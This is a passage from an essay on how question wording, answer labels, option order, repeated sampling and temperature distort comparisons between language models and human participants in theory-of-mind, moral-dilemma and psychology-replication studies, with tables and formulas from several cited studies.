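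However, the right answer to the new question was always "didn't know", so a model that always gave this answer would get a perfect score. Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one version the speaker probably didn't know, in another the speaker probably did, and the third gave no hint either way. They collected answers from 900 people and 270 answers from each model.

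People and GPT-4 changed their answers in the expected directions. LLaMA2-70B answered "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, so the story had some influence, but its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral version and the one implying knowledge. It also reported an inappropriate remark in every version of every story. GPT-4 reported one in 15% of neutral cases and 28% of those implying knowledge, close to the human figures of 19% and 30%. LLaMA2-70B therefore probably scored better than people largely because its default answers, that the speaker didn't know and that the remark was inappropriate, happened to match the answer key.

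The single wording had thus hidden an ability that GPT-4 had and made LLaMA2-70B appear to have one that it mostly lacked. Hu and colleagues describe such results as being wrong, or right, "for the wrong reasons". Stories in which the usual answer is wrong can show that a model was right only out of habit, but they would not have revealed GPT-4's ability, which appeared only when the question was reworded. GPT-4 was still unsure about the neutral stories more often than people were, in 42 of 90 answers compared with 28 of 303.

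Scoring may also matter. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 scored 92% on a faux pas test, close to the 95% scored by neurotypical adults. GPT-3.5 scored 84% in English, although it had scored close to zero on most items in Strachan and colleagues' study. The newer test awarded up to six points per story, while Strachan and colleagues focused on the one question about the speaker's knowledge. A model that answers "unclear" to that question could still get most of the six points.

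### Newer models, and people on the same items

All these scores come from models from 2023 or earlier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the newer evidence as showing that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but still make mistakes after simple changes to the tests.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories using Ullman's changes and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek R1. The models passed most of them, but Claude did worse with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself, and Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", Claude changed its answer to toys.

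Almost every model answered incorrectly on two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while he is out. In the other, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. The models mostly answered that Adu would look in the old place, although he could see the flower on entering. De Haan and colleagues suggest that answering correctly requires picturing the scene. But their version of the second story leaves out a sentence from Ullman's version, in which John "looks around the room". A person might reasonably take the question to be about where Adu expects the flower to be as he walks in. De Haan and colleagues didn't give the stories to people, so it is hard to tell whether the problem lies in the models or the stories.

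Human scores can be surprisingly low even on simple stories. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a task with four containers in which human scores for the correct container ranged from 59% to 71%. GPT-5 predicted 80–85%, and in its reasoning it often cited studies that had typically used only two containers.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 open-weight models with 613 people on the same passages, half with a true belief and half with a false one. People were right 82.7% of the time, the best models 74.5% and the average model 56.4%. These models were fairly small, so we can infer little from their scores about the strongest ones. Both people and models attributed a false belief more often when the passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than with "John looks for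 the book in the". Davinci-003's answers to Ullman's cat stories leaned the same way, so some of its sensitivity to the question may have been similar to people's. A study that used "thinks" for the model and "looks for" for people could produce a difference from the wording alone.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) is the best source comparing a more recent model with people. People and models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving characters and objects between rooms, for example so that one character was wrong about where another was. The same 120 goals appeared in five settings, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 people. But its success depended more on the setting than people's did, even though the setting should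 not affect the reasoning. The comparison isn't quite even, because people used a click-and-drag display while the models worked in text, and only people who had passed two simple tasks could take part.

The prompt can still hide an ability in models newer than GPT-4. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and 67 people play 150 rounds of a game against a computer opponent. The player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and the opponent is an employer who chooses whether to inspect, so predicting the employer's choice helps the player score. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points, significantly fewer than people. When asked to predict the employer's choice first, it averaged 27.8, not significantly different from people. GPT-5, which reasons before answering without being asked to, matched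 people with the plain prompt.

DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned much more when asked for a prediction first, but accurate reading of the opponent can't explain their gains. DeepSeek predicted the employer's choices no better than chance and Gemini did worse than chance, while GPT-4.1 did better. Players that switched choices more often tended to earn more, so the new prompt may have helped DeepSeek and Gemini partly by making them less repetitive.

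## Moral dilemmas: when the model answers the form of the question

A moral dilemma usually has no answer key, so researchers can check for a wording problem by asking the same question in two opposite forms. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. If you would help, you should answer "yes" when asked whether you leave the call and "no" when asked whether you stay on it. A chatbot that answers "no" to both questions recommends staying on the call in the first reply and helping your roommate in the second.

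*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found this pattern in most of the chatbots it compared with people. In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and several models responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. The prompts asked the models either to emulate a person making the decision or to give advice about it. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct.

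Nine of the dilemmas were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people in these. The other 13 set the benefits of a choice against a moral rule, in cases such as medically assisted suicide. People often show omission bias in such cases, a preference for doing nothing over acting, and the models showed it more strongly. 404 Media reports a similar pattern for questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

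If "no" always means not acting, a habit of answering "no" looks the same as a preference for inaction. In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues therefore varied the question so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. The models still favoured inaction, but most also leaned towards "no" whatever it meant. People did not show this bias. An earlier version of the article, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gives the sample as 490 and names GPT-4o as the exception among the models.

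A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. According to 404 Media, reversing the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. Even the most consistent model's answers shifted about twice as much as people's did.

This bias can decide the result of a study that compares a model with people. Suppose people approve of breaking a rule to save lives in half of the cases, and a model answers "no" to everything. If the question is "Do you approve?", the model approves in 0% of cases and looks much stricter than people. If the question is "Do you oppose?", it opposes in 0% of cases and looks much more willing to break rules. Either conclusion about the model's morals would be wrong, because it answers "no" to both questions.

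Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan describes their comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence about Llama, but only suggestive evidence about other companies' chatbots.

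### Separating the word from its position

A model that keeps answering "no" might favour the word itself, favour whichever answer comes second (people normally write "yes or no"), or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. Reversing the question doesn't distinguish these causes, because in all three cases the model answers "no" to both versions.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them with 1.35 million runs on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Several models were tested with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations. The 20 dilemmas came from Cheung and colleagues' materials, 19 of them with the story unchanged. Two dilemmas about a vet led some models to refuse, so the main analysis uses the other 18.

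The basic pair of questions differs by one word. After reading the story, the model answers either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" a particular action, using only yes or no. Answering "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second both favour the action, so a consistent model should give these answers equally often. The flip contrast, *d*, measures the difference:

$$d = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{approve}) - P(\text{no} \mid \text{oppose})$$

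A consistent model scores 0. A model that always answers "no" scores 0 − 1 = −1, and one that always answers "yes" scores +1.

Huang then repeated both questions with the options in the opposite order, "no or yes". This gives one contrast with yes first, *d_yf*, and another with no first, *d_nf*. A pull towards the word "yes" or "no" affects both contrasts in the same way. A pull towards the first or second option changes direction, because a different word now occupies that place. The average of the two contrasts therefore isolates the word, and half their difference isolates the position:

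$$\text{word} = \frac{d_{yf} + d_{nf}}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{position} = \frac{d_{yf} - d_{nf}}{2}$$

A negative word effect is a pull towards "no", and a negative position effect is a pull towards the second option. The two effects sum to *d_yf*, the contrast in the usual order.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest bias, a contrast of −0.91 with yes first. This corresponds to answering "no" about 95% of the time across the two questions. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21:

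$$-0.91 = -0.70 - 0.21$$

When the question ended with "yes or no", the tendency to answer "no" and the tendency to choose the second option both favoured "no". With "no or yes", they worked against each other and the contrast was only −0.48, so a researcher who used only that order would have measured about half the bias.

These figures leave out many replies that Huang's script could not read. The script could read 98.5% of Sonnet 4.5's replies to the "oppose" question when yes came first, but only 56% when no came first. The calculation used only the 43% of sets for this configuration in which all four versions got a readable answer. The bias is large, but its size is too uncertain to report to two decimal places.

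Reasoning greatly reduced the contrast. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's contrast fell to −0.22. But models did not always reason when asked to. At the low effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls, so a study that reported "reasoning on, low effort" would have mostly tested the model without reasoning.

### An attachment to the affirmative answer

The word effect still combines two things, because "no" is both a word and a rejection of what the question proposes. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels. One prompt asked for "A" for yes or "B" for no, another reversed the letters' meanings, and further versions changed the letters' order. With both verbs, this made eight versions of each question. Averaging over all eight cancels any preference for a letter or a position. Huang calls the remaining difference, the share of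 affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones, verdict attachment.

| Configuration | Contrast, yes first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment, A/B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8,000-token budget | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
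| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test, with a contrast of −0.08. But with letters as labels, its bias toward the affirmative answer was +0.42, meaning it affirmed about 71% of the time when a consistent model would have affirmed 50%. It often affirmed both that it approved of an action and that it opposed the same action. The results were similar with the labels 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39), so the letters did not cause the bias.

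Huang describes this as a component that the ordinary test hides. If so, something in the yes/no version must be cancelling it out. Alternatively, the attachment may appear only when a model has to translate its verdict into an arbitrary label. Luna would then be consistent when it answers in words but not when it answers with a label, which would still matter because many studies ask for a letter or a number.

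The attachment also depends on how the researcher words the opposite question. "Approve" and "oppose" are not strict opposites, because an undecided person can truthfully answer "no" to both. Huang therefore repeated the experiment on three configurations with a full rewording, so that the second question asked about the alternative course of action. This is closer to Cheung and colleagues' method. Luna's attachment with the letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. A pull towards the word "no" appeared instead, as the word effect moved from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's contrast became slightly more extreme, from −0.91 to −0.96, and Claude Haiku 4.5's went from −0.74 to −0.94.

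Luna's attachment changed much more than its average stance moved when Huang sent identical prompts again on later dates, so the wording is the likely cause. The +0.42 therefore applies to Luna with this particular pair of questions. The bias towards "no" in the two Claude models is better established because it appeared with both pairs.

### Close decisions show the bias most clearly

A model with a firm view can give consistent answers even if the wording pulls on it. To measure how firm each view was, Huang had the models rate the acceptability of the actions on numerical scales, using 24 versions of the question. The ratings produced a stance, θ, from −1 (firmly against the action) to +1 (firmly in favour). A logistic curve then related the stance to the probability of choosing the action:

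$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(\theta \pm m)/s\right)}$$

Here *p₊* is the probability when "yes" means choosing the action, and *p₋* is the probability when "no" does. The number *m* measures how strongly the wording pulls, and *s* measures how gradually the model's answers change as its stance changes. For the answer words, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning had *m* = −0.416 and *s* = 0.375. If its stance on a dilemma is 0, the formula gives a 25% chance of choosing the action when "yes" means choosing it and a 75% chance when "no" does. If its stance is −0.8, the probabilities are 4% and 26%. The value of *m* is the same in both cases, but the gap between the two probabilities shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 23.

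A small average bias is therefore better evidence that a model resists the wording when the model was close to undecided on many dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash had a contrast of −0.03, but it was close to undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas, so the wording had little chance to change its answers. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 and had a contrast of only +0.01. That is much better evidence of resistance to the words "yes" and "no", although the model also had a verdict attachment of +0.22 with the letters.

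Huang tested whether the fitted curve would hold for other dilemmas by predicting Haiku's average biases on ten new ones before looking at its yes/no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the observed effect was −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, and for position, assuming the old average would have been more accurate. The experiment supports the claim that Haiku's bias extends beyond the original dilemmas, but gives only modest support to the curve.

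### Letting the model answer in its own words

Researchers can avoid answer words and labels by letting the model write freely. One of Huang's twelve free-text prompts includes the instruction "State, in your own words, the single course of action you would take". Other models then read the reply and record which action the first model chose.

This approach requires models to commit to a choice and their replies to be easy to classify, and both conditions were mostly met. Huang collected 23,035 replies from 21 configurations and had two families of models classify them separately. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of the replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and in the 22,471 cases where both found a choice, they always recorded the same one. All 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had made a choice.

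These figures show that the replies were clear, but a clear reply could still depend on its prompt. Agreement between the methods is better evidence. The free-text choices agreed with the numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across configurations, and agreed equally well with the yes/no answers once Huang had averaged out the effects of wording and order. Three quite different ways of asking therefore gave similar results about what each model favoured.

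Huang tested no people and used the choice rates that Cheung and colleagues had already published. A comparison with people would also need people to write free answers, because the formats differ again if a model writes freely while people click "yes" or "no". The same classifiers could then label both sets of answers.

Asking in several ways can also show that an unusual answer is genuine. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99 in favour of sacrificing someone, while the models' average was −0.67. A misread scale is an unlikely explanation, because Gemini gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low did, and it chose the same kind of action in free text. Its answers seem to have given more weight to the consequences than the other models' answers did.

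### Case 1, Case 2, (A) and (B)

Labels and order can also affect answers to dilemmas that offer two described options. The Moral Machine experiment asked people what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one example, the car can carry on and kill three elderly people who are crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. Takemoto gave language models many such choices in *The moral machine experiment on large language models* and found that most models, like people, tended to choose saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

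In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) first repeated Takemoto's study on Meta's open-weight LLaMa2-7B-chat. They used the same settings and 50,000 scenarios, and got almost identical results.

Then they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", which often reversed the model's preferences. Swapping the two labels between the same outcomes also made a notable difference. The exact repeat could not have revealed this problem because it kept the same labels.

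Takemoto's scenarios also distributed the types of people to be saved unevenly between Case 1 and Case 2, so a preference for one label could look like a moral preference. If Case 1 saved the younger group in 60% of scenarios (an invented figure), a model that always answered "Case 1" would save the young 60% of the time and seem to value them more, regardless of the scenario's content. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models no longer had significant preferences on several of the dimensions tested and chose more or less at random.

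Small changes of this kind easily swayed all the models they tested. The same models were accurate under every wording when the scenario contained no real conflict of values. Huang found that newer models' answers also depended on the form of the question mainly when the decision was close. Researchers choose dilemmas because the decisions are close, so their studies use the questions most affected by this problem.

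Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models cannot be upheld. Their conclusion is convincing for findings that rest on one pair of labels, but too broad for the whole field, because averaging over labels and orders, as Huang did, can still recover a fairly stable stance.

Some researchers keep the original format so that models and people answer exactly the same question. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* does this with ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet. It acknowledges that models may favour certain positions and labels, but its main analysis uses the wording, options and scale that people had seen, and it examines these biases only in supplementary tests. This is reasonable because changing the question only for the model would introduce a new difference. But the comparison is fair only if the question's form affects people and models about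 equally. Randomly varying the order and labels of the options for both would keep the questions the same and remove much of the bias.

### When the answer should change

Changing the wording of a question often changes its meaning, and then the answer should change too, as it should have when Ullman made the popcorn bag transparent. Giving the same answer across all wordings is therefore not a sufficient test of a model, because a model that gave every action the same rating would pass.

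Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with moral judgements. Dillion and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and wrote a second version of each, changing the meaning with as few word changes as possible. In one case they changed a single letter, so that a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him".

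Each of 374 people, assigned at random, rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, a mini version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both sets, with ten runs per query. The instructions for both people and models included a warning that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that this was not an error.

| Original scenario | Reworded scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4 mini's average rating |
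|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut on a marathon course to win | Running on the course to win | −2.51 → +1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour gets in | An elderly mosquito | −2.36 → +1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

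GPT-4 mini rated running a marathon to win as slightly worse than cheating in one. On average, rewording a scenario changed people's ratings by 2.20 points, GPT-4 mini's by 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by 0.75. Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed by 1.18 and 1.25 points, which is closer to the change in people's ratings but still much smaller.

Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. The original scenarios were all clearly good or clearly bad, with no average human rating between −1.9 and +2.4, so a model could get a very high correlation mostly by sorting them into those two groups.

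Schröder and colleagues argue that the models respond to similarity in text rather than in meaning. The results for the two GPT models fit this well, but the evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur. Their ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated more strongly than people's did, but the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. A further analysis did find that a single line could not describe both how people's ratings changed and how these models' ratings changed.

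A model might also have read "shave" as a misprint for "shame", since correcting apparent typos is often sensible when people type into chatbots. The instructions warned against this, so ignoring the change was still a mistake, but it doesn't necessarily show a failure to understand shaving. People also disagreed about some of the new scenarios. Ratings for freeing rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93 on a nine-point scale, so the human average is a weak benchmark for that scenario. Schröder and colleagues tested older or smaller models without reasoning, so the scores shouldn't be taken as estimates for the strongest models of 2026.

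The test is just as useful for newer models. It needs both rewordings that preserve the meaning and rewordings that change it, because a model that ignores the text could seem reliable if researchers used only the first kind, and random variation in its answers could be mistaken for understanding if they used only the second.

### People are sensitive to wording too

Survey researchers have long known that wording and order affect people's answers. So perhaps a model that reacts to such changes is behaving like a person, and the effects are no reason to distrust it.

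In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and models the same text classification tasks and changed the instructions in the same ways for both. Using alternative labels or changing the label format affected both people and models. Typing errors and reversing the order of the labels affected people's answers less than the models'.

The reply is therefore partly right. If new labels change a model's answers, that alone doesn't show that the model behaves differently from people, because words such as "acceptable" and "fine" have slightly different meanings and a person may reasonably use them differently. A typing error usually adds no meaning, so a strong reaction to one is harder to defend. However, Li and colleagues studied classification, and models and people could compare differently on moral dilemmas, where people may hold firmer views.

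The effect of wording on a comparison with people depends on how much further it moves the model's answers than people's. In the Reddit dilemmas, reversing the question moved people's answers by 4.6 points and those of the most affected model by 33.7. Even if both moved in the same direction, the gap between them would change by about 29 points. A model that seemed 15 points less willing to act than people under one wording could seem 14 points more willing under the other.

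## Repeating psychology experiments on GPT-3.5: what many runs and a higher temperature can show

Huang spread more than a million runs over many wordings and orders. Researchers also commonly send a single wording many times and treat the replies as a sample of participants. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) did this with 14 psychology studies in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*.

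The studies came from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 published findings with thousands of people. Park and colleagues left out 14, mostly because they used pictures, handwriting or other things that a text-only model can't handle. They gave the other 14 to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the model that had failed Ullman's altered stories, and collected about 1,000 runs per study at the default temperature of 1.0. They could carry out the analysis they had registered in advance for only eight of these 14 studies.

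### Eight studies with results

GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the eight original findings (37.5%), while Many Labs 2, which tested people, reproduced four (50%). GPT-3.5 agreed with Many Labs 2 on three of the eight, though not the same three it reproduced.

Six of the eight studies have effects in the same unit, Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

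| Finding | Original study | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading about an orderly natural event makes people keener to pursue a goal | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| People trust others less when a text calls them "consumers" | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| People expect others to make the same choice as they do about a traffic fine | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| Students expect to be called on in class more if they haven't prepared | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 |
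| An expensive scarf seems a more generous gift than a cheap coat | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 |
| A parent with extreme traits is more likely both to win custody and to be denied it | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 |

Park and colleagues give the model's lower replication rate as one reason not to assume that its results apply to people. This is a weak reason, because the gap between 37.5% and 50% is a single study. The count can also be arbitrary. In the "consumers" study, the model's effect was almost identical to the human one but counted as a failure because its 95% interval, from −0.01 to 0.23, just included zero. With a few hundred more runs and the same average, it would have counted as a success.

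The effect sizes are better evidence that the model differed from people. GPT-3.5 predicted that the unprepared student would be called on much less often, the opposite of the human result. In the gift study, its effect was in the same direction as people's but about twelve times as large.

### Six studies with almost no variation

In the other six studies, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to a question that the analysis depended on in at least 99% of runs. For example, one study compares the moral views of liberals and conservatives, but GPT-3.5 gave its politics as strongly conservative in 1,026 of 1,030 runs and moderate in the other four, so there were no liberal responses to compare. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion as if they had one right answer.

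They then repeated these questions with the answer options in reverse order.

| Answer | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5, original order | GPT-3.5, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically conservative | 23% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Politically liberal | 38% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Prefers a 1% chance of a film star's kiss to a 1% chance of $50 | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| A chairman deserves "a lot of praise" for a helpful side effect | 1% | Over 99% | 4% |
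| Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people is permissible | 17% | 0% | Under 1% |
| Would go to a distant store for a discount on an expensive item | 32% | 100% | Over 99% |

The model almost always chose the last option in both versions of the political question. Its other answers in the same survey barely changed between versions. The "conservative" runs rated the moral relevance of authority at 3.34 on average and the "liberal" runs at 3.36, whereas conservative people averaged 2.81 and liberal people 1.88. The model's political label therefore does little to predict its moral views in the rest of the survey.

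Park and colleagues retested nine of the uniform answers with the options reversed, and six stayed the same, including the answer about pushing the man, so the order of the options doesn't explain every uniform answer. Researchers can't tell from uniformity alone whether an answer depends on that order, since the political answer was almost as uniform as the trolley answer.

### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand people

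Suppose that a model gives a certain answer with probability 0.98 and a researcher collects 1,000 runs. The standard error of the observed share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{1000}} = 0.0044$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about ±0.9 percentage points. It describes how often one model gives this answer to one prompt, whereas an interval from 1,000 people chosen at random would describe the population they came from. Collecting 100,000 runs would narrow the interval to about ±0.1 points, but would add no information about other prompts, other models or people.

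GPT-3.5 described itself as conservative in 99.6% of runs, and the same formula gives an interval of about ±0.4 points around that figure. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the figure fell to zero. The interval was correct for the original prompt, but anyone who took it as the uncertainty about GPT-3.5's politics would have been wrong by almost 100 points.

A closer human comparison would be to ask one person the same question 1,000 times, erasing their memory after each answer. This would measure that person very precisely. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) similarly argues that answers to one prompt, each from a fresh conversation, may be independent draws from a model's possible outputs but are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. Counting them as participants exaggerates the sample size and makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

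Running each prompt many times also makes trivial differences statistically significant. Suppose a model answers "yes" 98% of the time, and adding a comma to the prompt lowers this to 96.5%. With 100 runs per prompt, a standard test of this 1.5-point difference gives *p* = .52. With 1,000 runs it gives *p* = .04, and with 10,000 it gives a *p*-value below one in a billion. A significant result correctly indicates that the two prompts produce different outputs, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters or would appear with another wording.

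Two significant results can even point in opposite directions. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked language models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose small sums of money. They simulated 30 "LLM-participants" per condition, each a separate series of requests. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rated each outcome in its own prompt, it rated gains more strongly than losses, by 3.1 points on a scale from −50 to +50. When it rated all the outcomes in one prompt, it rated losses more strongly, by 1.4 points. Both differences were significant (*p* < .001), and a researcher who had used only one format would have had no sign that the other reversed the result.

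*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating the runs from one model as a cluster (a group of related observations) and planning the sample size accordingly. A study with one model and one prompt has only one cluster, so no number of runs can show how much results vary among models or prompts.

Low variance also causes a problem when researchers choose a sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two groups of people whose answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers need about 140 people per group, according to a standard formula. For a model whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the same formula gives three runs per group. Three runs might be enough to detect a difference between two prompts, but they couldn't replace 140 people.

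Running a model many times under a given configuration lets researchers measure how often it gives each answer and find rare answers that a handful of runs would miss. They can reasonably treat the runs as independent for these purposes, but the same standard error is wrong for a claim about people or about language models in general.

### How temperature changes the size of an effect

Cohen's *d* divides the difference between the group means by the spread of the answers, so it becomes very large if nearly all runs in each group give the same rating. The *d* of 9.25 for GPT-3.5 in the gift study is twelve times the human value, but the gap in generosity ratings need not be twelve times as wide. Temperature also affects *d* because it controls the spread.

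The invented questionnaire item from the beginning can illustrate this. The model's raw scores were 2 for the answer "4", 1 for "3" and 0 for "2". Call this condition A, and suppose that a different story in condition B swaps the top two scores, so that "3" gets 2 and "4" gets 1. The temperature formula then gives these results:

| Temperature | Average in A | Average in B | Difference | Cohen's *d* |
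|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.99 | 3.01 | 0.99 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.85 | 3.10 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.58 | 3.15 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3.32 | 3.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The model and the two stories are the same in every row, but *d* ranges from small to larger than almost any effect in psychology. Lowering the temperature increases the difference between the averages and reduces the spread, both of which increase *d*. A human effect of 0.7 would seem to match the model's effect at temperature 1 but be far smaller than its effect at 0.2.

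Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, found the same pattern in real data. They gave 14 text-based studies from Many Labs 2 to GPT-4o and three small open-weight models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B). They used temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 and collected 1,000 responses for each combination. At the two lowest temperatures, 0.1 and 0.5, twelve effects had a magnitude above 4, and the largest was 21.6. The largest human effect that Park and colleagues list in this unit is 2.5, from the original trolley study.

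Changing the temperature turned a significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction for Llama and GPT-4o in the study of unprepared students, and for Mistral in the gift study. The simple example above can't produce such a reversal, because condition A has the higher average at every temperature. With more answer options, or with earlier answers in the prompt, the average can change less predictably.

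Saynova and colleagues tested whether models could predict which findings would replicate with people. Temperature strongly affected the results here too. At 0.1, Mistral reproduced only 22% of the findings that had replicated with people. At 1.0, it reproduced 71% of them, and 83% of all the findings it reproduced had also replicated with people. This is promising, but it comes from only 11 usable studies. The scoring also counted a study as a predicted failure when the answers varied too little to calculate an effect, so a model that always gave the same answer would be counted as correct on every finding that had failed with people. The models' training data may also have included the results of Many Labs 2, which had been public for years.

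### Does a higher temperature supply the missing variety?

If a model's answers vary too little at temperature 1, a researcher could raise the temperature. This makes the answers more varied, but they may not vary in the way people's do.

Word association is a good test because people's answers are naturally diverse. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, used 490 cue words, such as "beach", for which about 100 people had each given the first words that came to mind. They gave each cue to three open-weight models 100 times at each of four temperatures. People gave 30 different first answers to "beach". At temperature 1, Mistral 7B gave 17 and Llama 3.1 8B gave four, while Qwen2.5 32B always answered "sand", the answer given by 47% of people.

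Rodriguez and colleagues also measured how typical the answers were. A model scores higher when it gives answers that many people gave, and the people averaged 1.67.

| Temperature | Mistral: distinct answers per cue | Mistral: typicality | Llama: distinct answers per cue | Llama: typicality | Qwen: distinct answers per cue | Qwen: typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 | 1.5 | 2.07 | 1.1 | 2.60 |
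| 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 | 6.8 | 1.81 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| 1.5 | 24.6 | 0.97 | 16.5 | 1.41 | 1.8 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 | 27.5 | 1.00 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

People gave 38.4 distinct answers per cue. Mistral came close at temperature 2, with 33.8, but its typicality had fallen to 0.63, and many of the added answers were ones that few or no people had given. Llama had the same problem to a lesser degree. Qwen's answers stayed typical, but even at temperature 2 it gave only 2.6 distinct answers per cue. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to one prototypical person rather than a group. None of the three models matched both the variety and the typicality of the human answers at any temperature tested.

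The temperature formula explains why Qwen changed so little. When there are two possible answers, the probability of the less likely one depends on the gap *g* between their raw scores:

$$p_{\text{less likely}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(g/T)}$$

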